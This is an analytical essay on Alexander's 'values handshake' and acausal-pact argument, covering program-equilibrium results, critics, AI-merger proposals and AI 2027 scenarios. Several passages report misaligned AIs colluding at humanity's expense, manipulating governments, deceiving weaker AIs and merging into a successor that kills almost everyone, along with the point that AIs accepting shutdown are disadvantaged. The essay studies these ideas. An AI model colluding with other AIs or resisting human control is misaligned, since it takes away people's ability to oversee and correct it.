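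FairBot needs unlimited time to search for proofs, but *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) showed that the result still holds if each program checks only proofs up to a sufficiently high length limit. Critch had asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two such programs would do, and all of them got it wrong at first.

Programs can also cooperate by simulating each other. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies what it does. When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one of them cooperates outright and all the others copy it. The average number of simulations is (1 − ε)/ε, or 99 if ε is 1%. With the same ε, the program loses a point only 1% of the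 time against an opponent that always defects. That opponent gains an average of 0.03 points, when it could have had 2 by cooperating.

The two kinds of program can also cooperate with each other, as Oesterheld showed in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022). He explained why in *49*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026). One simple proof-based program cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will". That is easy to prove about an opponent that either cooperates outright or copies the program's move. Superintelligences would therefore not all need to use the same method.

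A pact needs more than two parties, however, and with more than two the simulating program may never finish. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that a program with two opponents has to start two simulations, each of which leads to 2 − 2ε more on average. With ε at 1%, the tenth level would average more than 900 simulations. They solve this with a random sequence that all the programs can read and use to coordinate when to stop. The programs can then sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player more than the others could hold it down to.

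Separate universes have no common source of random numbers. The digits of π probably wouldn't work as one, because a program could tell from the digits it received that it was inside a simulation. But Cooper and colleagues also found a solution that needs no shared randomness, for games in which each player's payoff is the sum of what each player's action contributes. Alexander's multiverse might be such a game. If a superintelligence's payoff is the number of paperclips in all universes, that number is the sum of the paperclips in each universe, and each superintelligence affects only the number in its own.

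These results refute the claim that mutual prediction is incoherent, but they all assume that the players already have each other's source code. Barasz and colleagues asked whether their theorems meant that intelligent, rational agents would cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and answered "no, not yet", mainly because a perfectly reliable exchange of code is artificial. They also left open how three agents who know each other's code would agree to divide a prize, a problem much closer to what the pact requires.

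A commenter called bean made a similar point about Alexander's two rooms. Nobody can build a perfect simulation of you without information about you, so information must have left your room earlier. Alexander's superintelligences have had no such contact, so they must work out from first principles which universes exist and then find the superintelligences inside them. None of the theorems shows that this is possible.

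Alexander's description of the pact supports a weaker version, in which superintelligences calculate the "most likely distribution" of superintelligences elsewhere. This requires statistics about them, not a copy of each one. This version is much easier to believe, but a member of the pact would then have only a well-founded expectation that the others will keep the bargain.

### Heinen's dilemma

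Heinen (2022), in *Universes Out of Sync*, argues that acausal trade fails whether the simulations are perfect or imperfect. His argument against perfect simulations runs:

1. A perfect simulation is qualitatively identical to a real universe.
2. Real universes cannot communicate with each other.
3. So a superintelligence cannot communicate with its own perfect simulation.
4. Acausal trade requires a superintelligence to observe its simulations of its trading partners.
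5. So acausal trade cannot use perfect simulations.

The third step does not follow. Alexander's universes cannot communicate because nothing that happens in one affects another. A simulation runs on a computer inside its host's universe, so the host can observe it, however closely it resembles something elsewhere. Observing the simulation is not communicating with the universe it copies. If two people who have never met each work out the hundredth digit of √2, each knows what the other has written down, but no message has passed between them.

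Heinen also worries that what a superintelligence sees in the simulation will change its behaviour and make it depart from its "original path". But the other superintelligence has to predict that reaction too, as part of the path. This is a real difficulty, though it is the regress of mutual prediction again rather than a problem about communication.

Heinen argues against relying on imperfect simulations because small errors would grow over time, and nobody could detect them without seeing the other universe. More complex superintelligences would also outpace the simpler ones trying to simulate them. The members would need a "complexity ceiling", a limit on how sophisticated any of them could become, but they could agree on one only through the kind of trade that the ceiling was supposed to make possible.

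He is right that errors grow, especially in chaotic systems, but trade does not require perfection. Suppose your opponent predicts your choice correctly with probability *p* and cooperates only if it expects you to cooperate. With the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs, you can expect

- 2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1 if you cooperate, and
- 3(1 − *p*) = 3 − 3*p* if you defect.

Cooperating is better whenever *p* is above two-thirds. At 99% accuracy, it yields 1.97 points, compared with 0.03 for defecting. The members would not need to negotiate a complexity ceiling either, since each could trade with those it can predict and ignore the rest. Acausal trade would still work, but there might be many separate groups of traders instead of one pact.

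Heinen's last objection is that the Tegmarkian multiverse treats everything as mathematical, including consciousness, which we do not understand. This objection applies more to the afterlife than to the pact. To trade with a superintelligence, you need to know what it will do, but not whether it is conscious.

### One pact or several

Alexander says that joining the pact is always better for a superintelligence than staying out. A reader, deciusbrutus, proposed a third option, joining and then cheating. "Superduperintelligences" could behave like honest members until the merger, collect the benefits and then break the deal. The commenter kokotajlod, evidently the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, replied that the other members would see the plan in their simulations, since even thinking about cheating would be visible. A member that had really replaced its goals would also have no wish to cheat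 afterwards.

This is a good answer for members of equal ability, but beleester suggested that a stronger superintelligence might trick a weaker one into believing that its simulation was accurate. The weaker one could protect itself by refusing to deal with anyone it could not check, as FairBot does, but then it could not join a pact with stronger superintelligences.

Another reader, rahien.din, thought that a theorem published by the economist Bengt Holmström in 1982 ruled out the handshake. Holmström proved that no way of rewarding a team can share out exactly what the team produces, leave no member with a reason to change its behaviour, and also be efficient. Kokotajlod answered that the members can see everything the others do until they merge, and afterwards all want the same thing. The passage that rahien.din then quoted supports this reply, because in it Holmström defines the problem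 as one in which agents' actions cannot be observed by others.

Even if nobody cheats, a superintelligence may have nothing to gain by joining the pact. One commenter doubted that it makes sense to care about other universes. Kokotajlod replied that they are as real as Australia. That makes it reasonable to care about them, but it does not show that every superintelligence does. One that wants paperclips only in its own universe has no reason to give anything up for paperclips elsewhere.

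The commenter bobzymandias used this point to imagine a rival pact. Baby-eating aliens create a superintelligence that cares more about baby-eating in its own universe than in others. The general pact would replace most of the baby-eating there with a slight increase everywhere else, so the superintelligence refuses to join. It makes a pact only with others who will tolerate baby-eating and who want things it is happy to provide. This pact becomes a second superentity with its own afterlife for those who serve it, which is how bobzymandias accounts for the devil and hell.

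Such a superintelligence would refuse if the pact's gains in efficiency didn't make up for how much less it cares about other universes. Suppose the pact has a vast number of equal members and, by using resources more efficiently, produces *g* times as much of what they want. A superintelligence that cares *w* times as much about other universes as about its own gets a value of about *gw* by joining, because almost all of its share is in other universes, and 1 by staying out. If *g* is 1.5, one that cares equally about all universes gets 1.5 and joins, but one that cares half as much about the others gets 0.75 and stays out.

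A commenter who appears to be Armstrong suggested that there may be several acausal trade networks and that we would belong to only one. He jokingly compared this to early Jewish henotheism, the worship of one god among many. Alexander could reply that two networks have the same reason to merge as two superintelligences. This reply works only if each network can predict the other and both would gain from merging.

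In notes on *The Hour I First Believed*, Rice describes superintelligences that would never trade with anyone in another universe. An AI that judges its acts only by their effects may rewrite itself to cooperate with agents who will later examine its code, because the rewriting affects what they find. It cannot affect another universe, so it has no such reason to become an acausal trader. Rice calls the rewritten AI "son-of-CDT", after causal decision theory, and expects "pockets" of isolated universes that no one else will bother with because no one can influence them. Alexander's claim that every "sane" superintelligence joins the pact therefore depends on which decision theory counts as sane.

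### Whether the pact's values are moral

If a single pact did form, its values might still not be the moral law. Kokotajlod objected that few ethical systems, if any, give more weight to the interests of the powerful. When another reader defended weighting by power as a way to settle conflicts, Kokotajlod agreed it was better than war but called it "still worse than heaven". He thought some further arguments might bring the pact closer to benevolence, and linked to Oesterheld's work on cooperation across the multiverse.

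Alexander also argues that strong members might give up their advantage because they could have been weak. Rice finds it unclear what situation members should imagine themselves in before they knew their strength, and notes that Wei Dai and Holden Karnofsky have drawn opposing lessons from such reasoning. Dai concluded that one might care less about "astronomical waste", the loss of the vast number of lives that a future civilization in space could support. Karnofsky concluded that he should give more weight to worldviews that focus on the long term, because they are relatively neglected. If careful people disagree this much, superintelligences that cannot confer may not all reach the same answer.

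Gerdes objected that the pact satisfies its members' goals, which may be bad for the members themselves. This objection would apply even if every member counted equally. If a being were determined to torture itself, the pact would help it do so, whereas Gerdes would want it not to suffer. Said Achmiz replied that on forums like this one "utility" usually means a measure of preferences, not of pleasure. That makes the pact acceptable to utilitarians who want to satisfy preferences, but not to those who want to increase well-being. Achmiz added that this kind of utility cannot be compared between individuals or added up, so the pact would have no total to maximize.

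It is also unclear whether people could admire the members' preferences. Andrew Hunter joked that a superentity made partly of paperclip maximizers would have arbitrary desires, such as a ban on mixing fabrics in a garment. Kokotajlod answered that it might consist mostly of such members, depending on how hard it is to give an AI the goals its makers intend. Rice thinks it plausible that most superintelligences in the multiverse will follow one dominant law, but expects it to look "mostly alien to us". If most civilizations fail to give their AIs the goals they intend, the law will reflect their mistakes rather than their values.

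One possible reply is that altruistic superintelligences would want similar things, while those built with mistaken goals would want different things from one another. Suppose 10% of superintelligences are altruistic and the other 90% are divided equally among 900 unrelated goals. Altruism would then have 100 times the weight of any other goal in the pact, but goals like making paperclips would still have 90% of the weight between them.

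If every individual counts as one party, the members also have a reason to create what Rice calls "breeders", additional beings who want what their creator wants. Suppose two universes have ten billion inhabitants each and so have equal shares. If one superintelligence creates another ninety billion beings, its share rises to 91%. The other has the same incentive, so both may waste resources on a population race. The members could examine each other's histories and refuse to count anyone created to win votes, but they would then no longer be maximizing everyone's utility.

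Giving each universe one vote avoids the race but leaves open who casts the vote. Rice doubts that every universe will have a single dominant superintelligence, because several competing AIs may develop together. If each of them counts, a universe with a hundred gets a hundred times the influence of a universe with one. If they share a vote, each has less say than a superintelligence that eliminated its rivals.

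### Whether the superentity is God

Alexander calls the superentity all-powerful, but a commenter called Angra Mainyu argued that his premises rule this out. No member can affect any universe but its own, and combining the members does not change that. Nor can they prevent suffering in a universe that has not yet produced a superintelligence. Alexander concedes this limit for universes that no member controls, so he can consistently claim only that the superentity has complete power over its members' universes.

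Angra Mainyu also doubted that the superentity could be all-knowing or identical to the moral law. For every superintelligence, there are infinitely many universes too complex for it to simulate. And a being that values the moral law above everything else is not the law, just as a perfectly law-abiding citizen is not a legal code. Alexander could drop the word "identical" and say that the superentity always does what morality requires, but this would still depend on the pact having the right values.

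Irenist, a follower of the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, would not have called the superentity God even if Alexander were right about its powers. Irenist described it as a collection of "really powerful abacuses". For Thomists, God is "Being Itself" rather than one powerful being among others. On this view, everything depends on God for its existence, but the superentity depends on the universes that produced it.

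Alexander does say that the superentity is logically necessary, and another commenter, Deiseach, compared his multiverse to Aquinas's argument that some being must exist necessarily. But in the passage Deiseach quoted, some necessary things get their necessity from something else, and only a being that is necessary in itself is God. If the superentity must exist, it gets its necessity from the mathematics of the multiverse.

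moridinamael objected that suffering, long used as an argument against a good and all-powerful God, also counts against the superentity. Alexander can answer that the superentity does not control our universe and so cannot prevent our suffering, but he would then have to admit that it is not all-powerful. If we are living in one of its simulations, however, it has complete control over our world, and he would have to explain why a perfectly moral being chose to simulate so much pain.

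## Values handshakes in later work on bargaining between AIs, 2018 to 2026

Writers on AI took up the values handshake without the rest of Alexander's argument. The idea does not depend on other universes, an afterlife or God. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Values handshakes*, last edited in April 2021, describes them in one original sentence as a proposed form of trade between superintelligences. The rest of its text is Alexander's passage about paperclips and thumbtacks. Of the eleven posts listed below the text, only his story about the demiurge is older than the essay. Several of the others discuss how to set the terms of a bargain.

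AISafety.info's *What is a "value handshake"?*, written for newcomers to AI risk, uses the term more broadly than Alexander does. In its account, two AIs might divide the universe in proportion to their military strength if their goals are incompatible, or merge if their goals are compatible. Alexander treated dividing the universe as the alternative to a handshake, and his AIs could merge even if one wanted paperclips and the other thumbtacks.

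AISafety.info draws two opposite lessons from values handshakes. If several AIs are active on Earth and at least one is aligned with humans, their bargain might leave humanity in an acceptable position. But people can't count on several unaligned AIs to keep one another from becoming too powerful, because the AIs might cooperate at humanity's expense instead. Both lessons follow because a handshake protects only the goals of those strong enough to take part.

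The proposal that AIs should merge is ten years older than Alexander's essay, which gave the idea its name and its best-known example. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared two AIs to two companies that want to cooperate. Companies that trade have to bargain, enforce contracts and miss some opportunities because neither knows everything the other knows. Merging avoids some of these problems, but the larger company then finds it harder to get its managers and staff to act in its interest. Two AIs could avoid that difficulty by building a third AI to maximize a weighted average of their utility functions and giving it everything they own. They would only have to check the new AI while building it, which Dai thought much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running.

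Dai concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into one. Minds that could not merge might rewrite themselves to share a utility function, with a trusted third party to verify the change. The process might stop when two groups were left, because no third party would remain.

### What a merged AI would make

By Harsanyi's theorem, the merged AI's goal should be a weighted sum of its parents' utility functions. If *P* is the number of paperclips, *T* the number of thumbtacks and *w* the paperclip AI's bargaining weight, the merged AI maximizes

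*wP* + (1 − *w*)*T*.

Suppose that the universe has two regions. Region X can yield 10 paperclips or 2 thumbtacks, and region Y can yield 2 paperclips or 10 thumbtacks. If the AIs split each region 60–40 and don't trade, the paperclip AI makes 6 paperclips in X and 1.2 in Y, and the thumbtack AI makes 0.8 thumbtacks in X and 4 in Y. A merged AI with *w* = 0.6 compares the two uses of each region:

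- Region X is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 as paperclips and 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 as thumbtacks.
- Region Y is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 as paperclips and 0.4 × 10 = 4 as thumbtacks.

It therefore uses X for paperclips and Y for thumbtacks.

| Arrangement | Paperclips | Thumbtacks |
|---|---|---|
| 60–40 partition, no trade | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| Merged AI | 10 | 10 |

Both parents gain from the merger. The paperclip AI's larger weight does not affect the result, because any *w* between 1/6 and 5/6 would give the same 10 and 10.

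Suppose each region of the universe can yield either 6 paperclips or 6 thumbtacks. With *w* = 0.6, the merged AI values a paperclip more than a thumbtack, so it makes 12 paperclips and no thumbtacks. The thumbtack AI would rather fight. It has a 40% chance of winning, so if the war destroyed nothing, it could expect 0.4 × 12 = 4.8 thumbtacks. Even from a very destructive war, it could expect more than the zero thumbtacks it gets from the merger.

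No other weight produces the 60–40 mix that Alexander describes. Below one half, the merged AI makes only thumbtacks, and at one half it has no preference between the two products. The parents could set the weight at one half and add a tie-breaking rule, but if thumbtacks came to take even slightly fewer resources to make, the merged AI would make nothing else.

One fix is to choose the weights at random. The parents build a successor that has a 60% chance of caring only about paperclips and a 40% chance of caring only about thumbtacks. On average it makes 7.2 paperclips and 4.8 thumbtacks, which is what the parents could expect from a war that did no damage. After the draw, the losing side has no reason to honour the result, just as someone who has seen Omega's coin land heads gains nothing by paying. The parents can avoid this problem by shutting down before the successor makes the draw.

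But the same lottery would be a mistake in the first universe. A successor that cared only about paperclips would make 12 paperclips there, and one that cared only about thumbtacks would make 12 thumbtacks. The averages would again be 7.2 paperclips and 4.8 thumbtacks, which is no better than partition and much worse than 10 of each. The parents would have to settle the odds of every possible weight, and to do that well they would need to know what the universe can produce.

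Alexander also assumes that the AIs agree on the odds of a war. Dai's proposal allows for disagreement by averaging the parents' beliefs as well as their goals, but this can lose some of the gains from cooperation. Suppose the two AIs disagree about a fact, and each is 90% sure it is right. Both would gladly bet the whole universe on it, because each would think it had a 90% chance of winning. A successor with the average of their beliefs would put the odds at 50–50 and see no advantage in the bet over an even split, which would give each parent only half the universe.

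### Whether AIs could merge in practice

Dai returned to the subject in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), which traces the idea of merging to discussions in 2009 and does not mention Alexander's essay. The economist Robin Hanson had argued that people should want AIs to be law-abiding, because if AIs used the same laws among themselves as with people, humans could live comfortably off their property, like retirees in a foreign country. Dai replied that AIs able to merge would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so trying to preserve human legal institutions for them would probably be futile.

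Dai also argued that an AI that lets people shut it down or change its goals could not easily merge with one that doesn't, because the merged AI would either accept human control or not. If merging is a large advantage, the feature that makes the controllable AI safe would also put it at a disadvantage. Developers who wanted safe AIs to stay competitive would have to solve this problem too.

All of this assumes that an AI has a utility function it can hand over. The 2023 post *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* objects that AIs increasingly seem unlikely to have explicit utility functions, and that without them, proposing a merger of two AIs' utility functions is not much better than proposing a merger of two people's. The post also argues that reading each other's code would not help AIs much, and compares it to people trying to cooperate by looking at each other's brain scans.

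A possible answer is that the AIs need only find the parts of their neural networks that encode their goals, and build a successor that maximizes a weighted average of those parts' outputs. If some AIs' goals were easy to isolate, those AIs could merge and might outcompete the rest. But they would still have to understand each other's goals well enough to put them on a common scale.

The commenter rahien.din had raised a different practical problem under *The Hour I First Believed*, using Holmström's theorem about rewards for teams. Suppose two partners share their proceeds equally, and each can do work that is worth 10 to the partnership and costs the worker 6. Each would get back only 5 from their own work, so neither works, although both would be 4 better off if both did. A commenter who appears to be Armstrong answered that bargains usually hold because everyone would punish a defector.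 Rahien.din accepted that the bargain would be stable after the merger, but said the theorem applied earlier, when the AIs decide how much effort to contribute.

Kokotajlod replies that the AIs can watch one another until they merge. That rules out secret shirking, but AIs can also waste resources openly. If bargaining weights follow the odds of winning a war, each AI has a reason to build weapons before the two meet, so a handshake on Alexander's terms may not prevent an arms race even though it avoids the war. If both spend a tenth of their resources on weapons and the odds stay the same, the merged AI starts with a tenth less to divide.

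### Consensus-1

Alexander returned to merging in fiction. In one ending of *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario he wrote with Daniel Kokotajlo and others, an American AI, Agent-5, and a Chinese one, DeepCent-2, both have goals their makers did not intend. They persuade their governments to build up huge arsenals and then to make peace by replacing both AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. The governments believe it will serve both countries, but it is a compromise between the two AIs' goals, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone.

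An explanatory box describes how such a deal might work. Once AIs can choose a successor's goals, they can build one that follows the terms of a treaty. Replacing the old AIs is harder, because either side might keep some running in secret. But cheating becomes more dangerous as the replacement proceeds. If one side breaks the deal when the replacement is 30% complete, for example, it has to fight the 30% of its own infrastructure that already obeys the treaty, as well as all of its opponent's.

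This is a values handshake, and it illustrates AISafety.info's warning about unaligned AIs, although neither the story nor the box uses the phrase or mentions the 2018 essay. Alexander had a part in both works, so a connection is likely, but the idea could have come from Dai's 2008 proposal for a jointly built successor.

In *AI 2027 Response*, Gatlen doubts that the two AIs could manage a values handshake. The weaker one could not tell whether the stronger was deceiving it about the successor's design, and checking might take so long that people became suspicious or somebody built a more capable AI. Gatlen estimates, from intuition, a 90% chance that Agent-5 would need more than a year to extract and transplant its values with over 99% accuracy.

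Gatlen suggests a lottery instead, in which the AIs delete one of themselves at random. Suppose a conflict had a 50% chance of destroying both AIs, a 40% chance of leaving Agent-5 in control, and a 10% chance of leaving DeepCent's AI in control. If they agreed to a lottery that Agent-5 had an 80% chance of winning, each would double its chance of survival. The AIs would not need to combine their values, but they would still have to make sure that the loser had been deleted, and no stronger party exists to enforce the result.

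In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, the AIs keep their separate goals. Two misaligned AIs, Agent-4 and Deep-2, threaten war against an aligned one, Elara-3. The three agree to leave Earth alone and divide the rest of the universe. Deep-2 gets 50%, Agent-4 gets 25%, and Elara-3 looks after the remaining 25% for the United States and its allies. All three help design a new AI, again called Consensus-1, but its job is to enforce the division. Humanity survives and settles the galaxy because one of the AIs was on its side, which is closer to AISafety.info's hopeful lesson.

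The two misaligned AIs in this scenario get three-quarters of space, even though they had put their chance of taking over at only 10%. Elara-3 settles for less because it cares about the people a war would kill and would rather have a small share for certain than risk losing everything. If bargaining works like this, an AI with humane values has a weakness that a paperclip maximizer lacks, and the mixture of values they agree on will be less humane than the balance of power would suggest.

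### Bargains between universes

Setting the terms is harder between universes, where nobody can threaten war. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, studies the problem mathematically, building on Oesterheld's theory of cooperation across a large universe. Treutlein shows that the cooperators must all maximize the same weighted sum of their utilities to reach an outcome where nobody can gain without someone else losing. But he argues against setting the weights by variance voting, the method Oesterheld preferred, because it can leave some agents worse off than if they had not cooperated.

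Treutlein prefers to start from what each agent would get without a deal. The Nash bargaining solution maximizes the product of the agents' gains over that starting point. Suppose that a war would destroy a quarter of everything in the universe that yields 12 of either good. The paperclip AI could then expect 0.6 × 9 = 5.4 paperclips from fighting, and the thumbtack AI 3.6 thumbtacks. Peace saves 3 units, and the product is largest when each side gains half of them, which gives 6.9 paperclips and 5.1 thumbtacks. Agents who cannot communicate might all settle on this solution because it follows from a few plausible principles. They would still have to agree on the starting point, and Treutlein leaves open what that should be when there is no actual negotiation to break down.

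In his model, the gains also shrink quickly when agents doubt that partners with different values exist. Suppose there are two kinds of agent, utility grows with the square root of resources, and each agent assigns probability *p* to any other agent being of the other kind. In the symmetric case, cooperation multiplies an agent's expected utility by √(1 + (*p*/(1 − *p*))²).

| Probability that another agent is of the other kind | Share of resources given to the other kind's goals | Gain from cooperating |
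|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41% |
| 25% | 10% | 5% |
| 10% | 1% | 0.6% |

The gain falls for two reasons. An agent who thinks the other kind is rare gives it less, and also expects fewer of its members to give something back. The gain falls more slowly with logarithmic returns. Alexander's superintelligences would need fairly similar beliefs about who else exists, or many of them would have little reason to join his pact.

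Treutlein shows that some members of a pact can gain by leaving the Nash bargain and cooperating only with one another. Because cooperation between two agents can harm a third, every possible deal may give some group a reason to leave, if the remaining agents would respond by pursuing their own interests. This can happen even when each agent's utility is a simple sum of what happens in each universe. Alexander's claim that joining the pact is always better than staying out therefore fails in some cases, even among agents who all accept the same decision theory.

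If a pact does form, the regions in the earlier example could be whole universes. Suppose that the thumbtack AI controls X, which is better suited to paperclips, and the paperclip AI controls Y, which is better suited to thumbtacks. They make 2 thumbtacks and 2 paperclips if each works only for itself, but 10 of each if each makes what the other wants. On this reasoning, our universe would end up full of whatever it can produce more easily than other universes can, even if nobody here had any use for it.

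Andrew Critch, who had extended the proof that programs can cooperate by reading each other's code, came closer to Alexander's moral conclusion in *Acausal normalcy* (2023), which doesn't cite the essay. Critch thinks the usual stories about acausal trade overemphasize simulations and deals between two parties. Civilizations could instead reason about one another with arguments and proofs, which take far less computing power than simulations, and ask what would be acceptable to all the others at once. They would then arrive at shared norms, and he regards moral philosophy as humanity's rough attempt to work them out. His best candidates are norms about respecting boundaries, such as getting people's consent before entering their homes or visiting their planet.

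Critch's civilizations keep their own values and agree only on how to treat one another, so his argument requires much less agreement than Alexander's. Critch also strongly suspects that AIs would not automatically discover or obey these norms, whereas Alexander expects every sane superintelligence to join the pact. A reviewer on LessWrong doubted the parallel with human morality. In the reviewer's example, most civilizations might hate logarithmic spirals for some reason unknown to us, which would create a norm against them that no human philosopher had thought of. The reviewer added that humans might already count as defectors because of how they treat animals.

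Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, gives a more general reason to doubt that advanced minds will agree about what is good. People with different moral views now agree on the value of health and wealth, but largely because these are useful for almost any purpose. With enough technology, someone who wanted to maximize pleasure and someone who wanted to satisfy as many preferences as possible would build very different worlds. Superintelligent advisers would correct factual mistakes and bad logic, but people who started from different values could still reach different conclusions. In Alexander's essay, acausal trade produces the right answer about what is good, but MacAskill and Moorhouse mention it only as one of the strange questions that future people may have to make a deliberate effort to get right.

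Fewer works discuss the essay's theology directly. Stafiniak's *Deep Atheism, Existential Optimism, and the Fork in the Fragility of Value* (2026), written with Anthropic's AI model Claude, cites the essay as a counterpoint to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's "deep atheism", the view that reality is indifferent to what is good. Stafiniak is interested in the structure of the cosmos, not in bargaining.

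Alexander returned to the Tegmarkian multiverse in 2025, in an essay released in audio as Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *Tegmark's Mathematical Universe Defeats Most Proofs Of God's Existence* (2025). He used the hypothesis against arguments for God, although he had used it to construct one in 2018. The two positions need not conflict. In the 2018 argument, the superentity forms inside universes that already exist, even though that essay's conclusion uses the word "spawning". The argument could therefore hold even if a proof that the universe needs a creator fails.
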